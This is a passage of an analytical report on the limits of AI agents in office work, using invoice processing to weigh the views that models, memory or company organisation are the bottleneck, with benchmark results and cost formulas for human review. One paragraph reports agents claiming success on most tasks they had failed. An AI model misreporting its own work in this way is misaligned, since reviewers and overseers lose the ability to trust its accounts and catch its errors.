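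So some of Patel's critics also think the agents are the limit, but for other reasons. The reason matters to a company deciding what to do next. The next model may well fix an invoice agent that clicks the wrong button, but even a more capable model may keep querying the same supplier's deliveries by mistake if it has no access to the clerk's corrections.

### Agent memory in 2026

Agents now have several kinds of memory. Programming agents such as Codex and Claude Code can compress a long session into a summary and continue from there. Others keep files of notes or saved procedures, such as the skills in OpenAI's products. In Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People* (2026), the head of AI at Arca discusses agents for financial work with persistent memory and workflows that last several days.

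Patel appears to use some of this himself, judging by the advertisements he reads for his sponsors. One, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), says that the finance company Mercury turns his contractors' emailed invoices into draft payments for him to review. Another, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), describes an agent called Grok Bot that matches his notes to the right moments in a transcript once his human editor posts a rough cut. Paid endorsements are poor evidence of how well a product works, but the division of labour fits his argument, since software handles the invoices and cross-referencing while he still employs someone to edit.

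Patel doesn't think notes will ever be enough for whole jobs, and he repeated the saxophone comparison in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026). He also doesn't think developers can keep making the context longer. In his June 2026 essay, he calculated that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context. A million tokens, which Amodei compared to days of human learning, would take about 320 gigabytes. Newer designs can compress this memory, and Patel doubts that architecture is the main obstacle.

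The harder problem is getting what a model learns in one workplace into its weights. Training takes far more examples than a person needs. The code editor Cursor has a model that keeps learning from its users, but it learns only which suggested edits people accept, and it uses more than 400 million requests a day to do so. A clerk who corrects 20 invoices a week provides almost no data by comparison. Patel finds one method promising, on-policy self-distillation. One copy of the model has a week's work in its context, and training pushes the ordinary model to make the same predictions without that context. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an agent for a week, give it a thumbs up, and have it keep what it learned.

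That would bring new problems for a finance department. An auditor can read a bad note and delete it, but can't do that with a change spread across billions of weights. A company that tested its payment agent in January would be running a different one by June. Patel also expects customers to find it hard to leave a supplier whose model has months of experience with their organisation. Separate weights for each customer are cheap to run only if thousands of requests arrive at once, so large companies would probably benefit first.

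People disagree about how soon this will come. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave the same odds for the end of 2028. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei's hunch was that in one to three years a model could match an editor with six months' experience.

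Patel has since become much more optimistic about AI in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because it will speed up AI research. Earlier in the year he would probably have said this was most of a decade away. But he hasn't changed his mind about the models on sale today. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor".

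### What would settle the disagreement

The most direct test would be to leave an agent in one job for six months and track its error rate. A company could run two copies on similar invoices, wiping one copy's memory every week and leaving the other's intact, and compare both with a newly hired clerk. The company would have to use the same underlying model throughout, because otherwise an upgrade in month four would look like learning.

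If the copy with memory improved about as much as the clerk, notes would be an adequate substitute for learning in this kind of work. If it improved for a few weeks and then stalled while the clerk kept getting better, Patel would have a strong case. If the two copies did equally well, that would suggest that the job never needed much learning or that the notes were no good. The company should count the hours staff spend writing and tidying notes, because a low error rate would be less impressive if a clerk spent one day a week maintaining the agent's memory. It should also count how often the agent repeats a mistake that someone has already corrected.

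Measurements matter here because impressions can mislead. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. Neither cited an error rate for an agent that had done the same office job for six months.

The timing of adoption could also test the "cope" argument. If companies that have already connected their agents and trained their staff use them much more within weeks of a better model's release, the old model was probably limiting them. OpenAI's own finance and legal staff, who took up Codex only after it improved, look like an example. If use rises when a company connects its accounting system to a model it has had for a year, the model was not the main obstacle.

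## The view that the way companies organise work is the limit

A company could connect a capable agent to its accounting system and still pay its suppliers only slightly sooner, because an invoice spends most of its time waiting for people. Some executives and consultants think this is the main reason agents have changed so little. They argue that agents speed up single tasks, but a company gains only when it also changes the approvals, handoffs and jobs around those tasks. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) places most of today's AI use at the stage where AI helps staff with single tasks but bottlenecks elsewhere limit the benefit.

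*'Close to zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, could name almost no large process that a company or government had truly rebuilt around AI. Warner called such projects "politics projects". Accenture sells them and sponsored the event where he spoke. Companies that sell AI models also have a reason to blame their customers' organisations, because that is more comfortable than blaming a weak product. Anthropic's filing to go public, for example, lists resistance to change inside organisations as an obstacle to its growth (Peck, 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*).

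### Twelve days for one invoice

Suppose the company's next order of 40 chairs arrives complete and the $6,000 invoice is correct. The invoice waits a day in the mailbox, and a clerk then spends 20 minutes entering and matching it. The head of the department that ordered the chairs approves it nine days later, and the company pays it two days after that, in the next batch of payments. An agent could start as soon as the email arrives and finish the clerk's part in a minute.

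The company could also change the approval rule. The department head already agreed to the purchase when signing the order, so the company might stop asking for a second approval when the price and quantities match. A different person would still authorise the payment.

| Stage | Today | Agent only | New rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the mailbox | 1 day | None | 1 day | None |
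| Entering and matching | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Waiting for approval | 9 days | 9 days | None | None |
| Waiting for the payment run | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total, to the nearest day | 12 days | 11 days | 3 days | 2 days |

If the supplier offers 2% off for payment within ten days, the company gets the $120 discount by adopting the new rule, not by installing the agent alone. The rule requires only the matching software described earlier, not AI. So when a company redesigns a process and installs an agent at the same time, some of the gain it credits to AI probably comes from the redesign.

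The agent helps more when the approval requires some thought. A bill for logistics services may have no delivery record, so the department head has to work out whether it is right. An agent could attach the contract, previous bills and relevant emails, so that she can decide in two minutes instead of putting it off for a week.

Getting people to accept a new rule can be harder than writing it. The department head loses a veto, and someone has to answer for a wrong payment. Rob Hornby, joint chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". His examples included a bank that might have to pay when an agent buys something a customer didn't want.

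Even with the nine-day wait, the agent saves 19 minutes of work per invoice. At 1,000 invoices a month, that is about 317 hours, or roughly the work of two full-time clerks. But the company saves money only if it gives those clerks other useful work, hires fewer people or cuts jobs. If the saved time only makes ten clerks' days less hectic, the company pays the same salaries plus the bill for the agent.

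### When faster work makes the queue longer

Greg Ulrich of Mastercard warned at the same Fortune event that speeding up one step of an 80-step process creates a backlog at the next. This happens if the faster step had been holding work back. If the clerks had 400 invoices waiting, an agent could send all 400 to the department heads in an afternoon. After that, the department heads would receive invoices at the rate suppliers send them, as before.

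A more lasting problem arises when the agent's mistakes come back to the people who check its work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard formula from queueing theory to this problem. If invoices arrive at random and one clerk handles them, the average wait before she starts on an invoice is ρ/(1−ρ) × (1+c²)/2 × m, where m is the average time she spends on each invoice, ρ is the share of her time she is busy, and c is the standard deviation of the time per invoice divided by its average. An agent that lowers m can still lengthen the wait if it raises c enough.

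Suppose she needs exactly 20 minutes per invoice by hand. With an agent, she spends four minutes checking each draft, but one draft in 20 has an error that she misses and later spends three hours fixing. Her average time per invoice falls from 20 minutes to 13. But if she was busy 60% of the time before using the agent, the average wait rises from 15 minutes to 42, because each three-hour repair delays the invoices behind it. If she was busy 95% of the time, the average wait falls from 190 minutes to 106. The same flawed agent can therefore shorten waits for an overloaded team and lengthen them for a team with time to spare.

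The best measurements of how gains from AI shrink from one stage of a process to the next come from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues think stages that still need people, such as reviewing code, held back the rest of the gain.

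These figures don't depend on anyone's impressions, but they don't show that company bureaucracy is the bottleneck. Many public GitHub projects have no managers or approval chains, and the data leave out software that companies write for internal use. If reviews are slow because the agents write poor code, the agents are the limit. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, and they think better models might ease the bottleneck.

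It may even be sensible to put off reorganising until the agents improve. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a process with one easy and one hard step, and rates AI quality from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the company does best without AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it should use AI only to help with the easy step. Above that, it should hand over both steps as a single chain, and each further improvement in the AI then saves more than before. A manager whose AI scores 0.9 is therefore right to leave the process as it is, even if this looks like resistance to change. Slow reorganisation can thus result from what agents can't yet do.

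### The comparison with factory electrification

Warner compared today's companies to early factories that used electricity only for lighting. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. The bigger gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work. Electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity, according to figures collected by Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank.

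The comparison explains how a useful technology can disappoint for a long time, but it is a poor basis for estimating how long agents will do so. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants and scrap machinery that still worked. By contrast, as Johnston and colleagues point out, staff can try a new way of working with agents at fairly low cost. A company can change its approval rule in a few weeks if the right people agree, so a delay of decades would need another explanation.

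Agents also change much faster than motors did. Ulrich said that consulting tools Mastercard built about a year ago are already "quaint" and that the company is rebuilding them. A company that designs a process around the weaknesses of this year's agent may have to redesign it next year, which is a reason to wait. People also choose electricity for the comparison because they know it succeeded, but many other technologies that disappointed at first never got better.

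More recently, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that manufacturing plants that used more AI were less productive at first, by 1.33% for each standard deviation of AI use. They used US Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before today's agents existed. The early adopters that got through this adjustment period later grew faster on average. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later growth a productivity J-curve. Older plants had the largest losses, and about half of their loss was linked to dropping management practices that had worked. This suggests that reorganising around a new technology can also harm a company.

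### What executives report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted from 4 May to 8 June 2026. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to it, about the same share as a year earlier. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents beyond pilots rose from 27% to 40%, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%.

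Large companies deployed many more agents, but the share of respondents who saw any effect on earnings didn't change. That seems to support the view that organisation is the limit, though it could also reflect how narrow the deployments still were. Across all respondents, no more than 12% were scaling agents in any one function. The share was highest in IT, and was 7% in human resources and 5% in strategy and corporate finance. With so few companies using agents widely in finance, earnings would probably have changed little even if all those agents had worked perfectly.

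McKinsey's main argument for redesign rests on 92 "high performers", who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But the high performers also spent more on AI, and in most functions they were more than three times as likely to be scaling agents. The survey can't separate these possible causes. Success may also have come first, since a company that already makes money from AI has more reason to reorganise around it.

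In November, the outsourcing and consulting firm Genpact, which calls itself "the Agentic Operations company", published a survey with a similar message, *79% of Enterprises Report AI Agents in Production* (2026). Deloitte's 2025 survey put the figure at only 11%, and growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Elena Christopher, who led Genpact's research, acknowledged that some of the 2,005 executives surveyed may have counted chatbots and copilots as agents, according to Mills's *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*. Only 20% reported broad, consistent use across several functions.

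On average, the executives said that 49% of the AI projects they had funded over the past two years had delivered the value they expected. The most common obstacle, named by 46%, was putting the saved time to use, although 77% said they had a defined approach for doing so. The ten clerks with a less hectic day are an example of this problem. Christopher told Mills that freed time doesn't add capacity until someone is responsible for how it is used.

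Genpact also found that nearly half of the companies it ranks as "Leaders" had fully tied AI to specific lines of profit and loss, compared with 7% of the rest. The comparison is partly circular, because Genpact had just made getting value from AI one of its ranking criteria. McKinsey and Genpact both rely on what respondents say about their own companies, and both sell help with the reorganisation they recommend.

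Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, had no such service to sell. They worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. Even among the 69% of firms that used AI, at most about one in six had seen an effect on productivity.

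The survey's timing limits what it can show about agents. The most common use of AI was generating text, and the survey ended before even OpenAI's finance and legal staff had switched to Codex. The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% on average and cutting jobs by 0.7%.

Measured financial returns aren't much more informative so far. In November, Peck reported data from Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, showing that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at the S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Both measures would be flat whether companies had deployed too few agents, deployed agents that made too many mistakes, or failed to reorganise around good ones.

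### Four companies that changed course

Companies' experiences show more of what redesign involves. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at four companies that had ranked near the top of a Fortune survey for their use of agents.

For the first year, Kyndryl, which runs IT systems for other companies, counted its agents. Its chief information officer, Kim Basile, said the count "wasn't telling me the true story", and the company now looks at whole business processes instead. Salesforce had hundreds of agents and cut back to a few that it strongly believed would bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's internal use of its own products. Neither executive knew how many workflows now involve agents.

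Freeport-McMoRan, a mining company, was more selective from the start. It looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and used the kinds of data that agents handle well. It is now introducing agents in about ten areas, with its best result so far in customer invoices. These are harder to process than invoices for standard products because the price depends on which by-products are in each load of material. Over six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The company reports significant savings but gives no figure, and it plans to extend the system to other products.

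Adobe used agents to rebuild an internal help desk that serves more than 30,000 employees. It judged the project partly by whether tickets closed faster. Toni Vanwinkle, who co-chairs AI at the company, also wants to know what employees achieve with the time saved, such as whether a salesperson won the client.

All four companies are enthusiastic about agents, and Adobe and Salesforce sell them. Their accounts still support part of the argument, because Kyndryl and Salesforce did not get the results they wanted by adding more agents. But those two say they mainly changed where they used agents and how they judged them. None of the four gave Fortune before-and-after figures for approval times or staffing. Freeport-McMoRan may have succeeded as much because it chose a suitable process as because it reorganised that process, and someone who thought the agents were the limit would also recommend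 choosing a suitable process.

### Whether any result could count against it

The claim that organisation is the limit is hard to test because it can explain any result. Its supporters can credit any savings from an agent to good process redesign and blame a lack of savings on too little redesign. They can even use the J-curve to present a loss as an early stage of success. A consultant who wants the claim taken seriously should say beforehand what will change in which process, what gain to expect, and by when.

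*Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, comes closest to a proper test of this view. In a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some received information about how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the others, with the largest gains among the most successful firms. The experiment didn't give them a better model, so the models' abilities can't have been the only limit.

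However, the start-ups received information, so the result is at least as good evidence for the view that companies don't know what AI can do for them. The new uses were mostly in product development and strategy, and a start-up seldom has a department head who holds invoices for nine days. An older company might learn the same things and be unable to act on them.

A large company could run a better test on its own invoices. Suppose it has 40 offices and randomly assigns ten to get an agent, ten to get the new approval rule, ten to get both and ten to carry on as before. After six months it compares the cost of each correctly paid invoice, including the time spent on corrections. If organisation is the limit, the saving in the offices with both should be clearly larger than the savings from the agent alone and the rule alone added together. If the agent alone brings nearly all the benefit,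 the company had too few agents. If the offices with both spend most of their time correcting the agent's mistakes, the agent isn't good enough yet.

A better model would test this view too. If approvals are the limit and the company changes only the model, the invoice should still take about 11 days, however few mistakes the new agent makes. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that faster agents may even make work harder to organise, or at least make the difficulty more noticeable. If so, waiting for people should take up a growing share of the total time as models improve.

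A company may be able to check whether the way it organises work is the limit without running an experiment, because many accounting systems already record when each step happens. If clerks are still typing in invoices that an agent could read, the company isn't using the technology it has. If invoices keep going back for correction, the problem is more likely to be the agent. Complete and correct invoices that sit untouched for nine days suggest that the approval rule is causing the delay.

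## How reliable agents are on office work, and what human review costs

How often invoices come back for correction depends on how reliable the agent is, and the views first differ over this reliability. People who think companies use too few agents assume that a clerk can catch the remaining mistakes cheaply. People who think the agents themselves limit adoption expect too many mistakes, or mistakes that a clerk won't notice. Those who blame the way companies organise work can accept either view, because an invoice that waits nine days for approval is late whether a person or an agent entered it.

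### Success per step and success per case

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to process an invoice, from opening the email to making the bookkeeping entry, and a single wrong step makes the result wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it gets 82% of invoices right (0.99^20). At 95% per step, it gets only 36% right. To get 99% of invoices right, it would need 99.95% per step.

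This estimate is too pessimistic if the agent notices and repairs some of its errors. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models from late 2025 in a simulated online shop. In one task a customer asked about graphics cards from Vortex Labs, which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found nothing at first, but tried other searches. An agent that repairs half its errors would get 90% of the 20-step invoices right instead of 82%.

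When steps fail together, the sum also overstates how many invoices the agent gets wrong. A blurred scan may cause an agent to misread the supplier's name, pick the wrong order and suggest the wrong account code, but those three errors spoil only one invoice. If every failed step fell on the same 1% of invoices, the agent would get the other 99% right.

Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) tests agents on HR, IT service and other business systems. Claude Fable 5, the leader in July, passed 79% of the individual checks but passed every check on only 51% of the tasks. One sample task has five checks, including whether a folder for the auditors contains exactly four files and whether two IT incidents are resolved but not closed. If every task had five checks and the checks failed independently, the model would have completed only 31% of the tasks. It did better than that probably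 because its failures cluster in the harder tasks, but a manager who saw only the 79% would still greatly overestimate how many tasks it completes.

### What current agents score

Older results are a poor guide to today's agents. CRMArena-Pro, published by Salesforce researchers in 2025, tested agents on work with customer records. Leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the whole request came in one message, but only 35% when they had to ask for missing details over several messages. They were also poor at protecting confidential information.

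More recent scores come from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Zapier sells software that connects business programs, and Mercor sells data for training AI models.

| Benchmark | The work | Who or what grades it | Best score | Reported by |
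|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Requests that involve several business programs, such as email and customer records | A program that checks the final records | 65% of whole tasks in finance, 43% in HR | Zapier |
| APEX-Accounting | Month-end bookkeeping for fictional companies | A language model applying accountants' criteria | 71.5% of criteria | Mercor |
| APEX-Agents | Projects for bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | A language model applying professionals' criteria | 84.2% of criteria | Mercor |
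| APEX-Agents, separate run | The same kind of projects | Artificial Analysis' own version of the test | 59.1% of whole tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many in design, architecture and video | People comparing the result with a professional's | 15.8% of whole projects | Center for AI Safety |

The scores differ so much partly because they measure different things. In January, *APEX-Agents* (2026) reported that the best model completed 24.0% of tasks. The 84.2% is the share of criteria met, and an answer can meet most of its criteria and still get an important figure wrong. The 59.1% is a fairer comparison with the January result because it counts whole tasks, although Artificial Analysis' ranking appears to leave out the Gemini 4 models that lead Mercor's. Results also vary by profession. In Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the best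 models meet 95.3% of the criteria in consulting, 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law.

AutomationBench is the closest of these to the internal processes of an ordinary company. In each of its more than 600 tasks, an agent works alone in a small simulated business and can't ask questions. One sample task is to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and tell the right team. Two other customers have nearly the same name, the exchange-rate sheet has an outdated row, and the rule about whom to tell is in an email. The agent fails if it updates the wrong customer's deal or notifies an extra team.

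Progress on these tasks has been fast. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported a top score of 48.6% on a version that counts objectives instead of whole tasks. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* now lists Gemini 4 Neon at 79.3%. That score counts only objectives completed without breaking a business rule. If broken rules are ignored, the model completes 94%. Most of the remaining failures are therefore broken rules of the kind that worry an accounts department, such as when an agent does the job but also changes or sends something it shouldn't.

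Accounting has been harder for agents. For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had 42 accounting experts write 160 tasks about ten fictional companies at month-end. A typical task is to reconcile two sets of figures and explain the difference, and the agent must find the roughly seven relevant files itself. In July, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, report that for 58% of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any of its eight attempts. The best score has since risen to 71.5% on a smaller set of 100 tasks, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share on the first try.

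Kern and colleagues attribute about seven in ten failures of the top three models to flawed reasoning. For example, a model might find a discrepancy early on but leave it out of the final journal entry. Software designed to resemble a specialised accounting agent raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average. That favours the view that the models were what limited adoption, at least for this work and in July, although the test left out the memory, accounting skills and controls that a finished product would have.

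The two figures most often quoted for office work in general are harder to interpret. GDPval, OpenAI's set of work samples from 44 occupations, now has several versions. In Mercor's run, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.3% on the public tasks but 75.8% on an extended version with tasks Mercor wrote. The new tasks may be harder, or models may have learned something about the public ones in training. Mercor doesn't explain what the percentages measure. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses Elo ratings, as in chess. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares models' work in pairs on 220 tasks. A high rating means judges prefer a model's work to that of its rivals, but the preferred work may still contain errors, such as a wrong total in a spreadsheet.

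Agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, but it covers very different work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in all. An agent's failure to animate an advertisement is weak evidence of whether it can match invoices. Success did not fall as projects got longer, which is relevant to the 20-step calculation because it suggests that a long process isn't always harder for an agent than a short one.

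A company can't use any of these scores to predict the error rate on its own invoices. APEX-Accounting may overstate it, because its files contain deliberately planted contradictions and most real invoices contain none. Other benchmarks may be easier than real work: *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. In an office, working out what the task is and who has the missing document can be most of the job.

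### READY: scoring the agent and the reviewer together

These benchmarks all test an agent working alone, but companies would seldom use one that way. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose testing the agent and its human reviewers as one system. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

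The company first defines what counts as a correct case and sets a target Y for the share of cases that must end correctly. It then lists candidate oversight policies. For each policy π, the reliability R(π) is the probability that a case drawn from the normal workload ends correctly, and C(π) is the expected cost per case, including the agent and the people. The company chooses the policy with the lowest C(π) that has R(π) of at least Y. It can also add a condition, such as a limit on the chance of a severe loss.

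In the simplest kind of policy, the agent finishes the case and gives it a score, such as how confident it is. The company accepts cases that score above some threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. If c is the share accepted, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

C = agent cost + (1 − c) × review cost

For example, if a company accepts 70% of invoices without review, 98% of those are right, and reviewers get 95% of the rest right, then 97.1% of all invoices end up correct. A lower threshold for skipping review would save reviewers time but let more errors through.

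The company decides whether to review a case after the agent has finished it, so it can run the agent once on a few hundred old cases and test every review threshold on the saved results. If people step in halfway through a case, their corrections change what the agent does next, so the company has to run or simulate each review policy separately.

Trying many thresholds on the same cases tends to pick out one that did well by chance. Chatrath and colleagues therefore choose the policy on one half of the cases, freeze it, and test it on the other half. It passes only if the lower bound of a 95% confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target. If it fails, the company needs new cases to test an adjusted threshold. Even if every test case ends correctly, it takes 299 cases to show with 95% confidence that reliability is at least 99%, and 598 to show that it is at least 99.5%.

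### The trial on clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. Each audit is a question about a patient's record, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the right blood tests, apply the medical definition, answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and give its confidence as a percentage. The target was 76%.

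| System | Right when working alone | Share sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | Lower bound | Met the 76% target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

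Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet 5 gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so the only usable threshold was one that sent every answer to human review.

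Both systems in the trial ended up well above 76% because Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points higher when choosing the threshold, to guard against luck. On the same terms, a company picking cases at random would have had to review nearly half of them with either system. Picking cases by the system's confidence instead reduced the share reviewed by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and about eight or nine for GPT-5.4. The review share at a single target can be misleading. Qwen 3.7 Plus had a better confidence signal than MiniMax M3 and the same accuracy, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary.

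A bigger weakness is that no one actually reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases sent to them right. Answers accepted without review were always less accurate than that, however strict the threshold, so no policy in the trial could exceed 90% accuracy. This also explains why every system needed more than 90% of cases reviewed once the target rose five points to 85%, close to the reviewers' assumed accuracy.

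The audits resemble some office work. Checking an expense claim against a travel policy also means finding evidence in a long record, applying a written rule and giving a verdict that someone else can check. But the audit percentages apply to office work much less well than READY's method does. The correct answer was "indeterminate" in a fifth of the audits, which would be a lot for invoices, and the agents only gave opinions and didn't change anything in any system. A company that pays suppliers would also never accept 76%. A total that doesn't match the order, a new supplier or an unusually large amount is a better warning sign than an agent's stated confidence, and READY can use any of these signs to decide which invoices go to review.

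### Knowing when it is wrong

A company can use an agent that is often wrong if it can find the errors without checking every case. A model can help by admitting when it doesn't know, and models differ greatly in how often they do. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a share of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from October, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

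If those rates applied to 100 invoices whose order number the agent couldn't work out, GPT-6.2 Astra would enter a wrong number on 59 and Gemini 4 Argon on four. The rates may not apply, because the test measures recall of facts, and an invoice agent can look things up. A model that rarely guesses may also answer fewer questions correctly. But the rates differ enough that a company choosing between two agents should test both on invoices with the order number missing and see how often each one guesses.

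An agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it succeeded. In one analysis of older models, Zapier found that Claude Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A reviewer who checked only the tasks that agents reported as failed would have missed most of the failures.

Another way to find errors is to run the agent several times and review the cases where its answers differ, but this works only if the errors vary. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) covers 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, with five attempts each. GPT-5.5 was right on 66% of single attempts and got 50% of the questions right all five times. If every attempt at every question had had the same 66% chance of success, it would have got only 13% of them right all five times. It tended to fail on the same questions each time, so a second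 run would often have repeated the mistake. In 57% of the failures that Artificial Analysis classified, the model had settled on a wrong interpretation early and stuck to it.

Other results were less stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81% of the questions at least once but only 41% every time. In APEX-Accounting, no model got more than 2.6% of tasks fully right in all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% in at least one of the eight. A company pays each invoice once, so its error rate depends on single attempts, not runs of eight. But repeated runs show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. If it always fails on invoices for logistics services, the company can send those to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent, which it can't do if the agent fails on different invoices each time.

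### What one case costs

A simple formula combines these factors using the residual error rate, which is the share of cases where an error gets past every check and takes effect.

Automated cost per case = agent cost + review share × review cost + residual error rate × loss per error

Suppose the agent costs $0.50 per invoice, a clerk reviews 30% of invoices at $4 each, and 1% of invoices still end up wrong. Before counting errors, an invoice costs $0.50 + 0.30 × $4 = $1.70. Suppose that a clerk doing the whole job by hand costs $8 and makes errors on 0.5%. If L is the average loss per error, automation is cheaper as long as

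1.70 + 0.01 × L < 8 + 0.005 × L

which means as long as L is less than $1,260.

If a typical error costs $100, mostly in staff time to fix it, the total cost per invoice is $2.70 with the agent and $8.50 by hand, so a company with 1,000 invoices a month saves $5,800 a month. If a typical error means losing the $6,000 for the chairs to a fraudster, the total is $61.70 with the agent and $38 with the clerk. The clerk is then the better choice, even though the agent costs about a fifth as much before errors are counted. An agent whose residual error rate is no higher than the clerk's would be cheaper whatever an error costs.

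The break-even loss per error is the extra cost of manual work divided by the difference between the two error rates, so it is very sensitive to small changes in reliability. If the residual rate were 0.75% instead of 1%, the break-even loss would double to $2,520. Many companies don't know their clerks' error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, so they would have to measure it to know whether their own loss per error is above or below break-even.

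The agent's own cost matters less for short tasks. On AutomationBench in July, Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $0.49 per task and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly $1.50. But long accounting tasks can be expensive. When Kern and colleagues set a limit of $50 per attempt, Claude Fable 5 cost about $32 and Muse Spark 1.1 about $5, though their scores were within four points of each other. The formula also leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system, which a company must spread over all its cases.

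### How often reviewers miss errors

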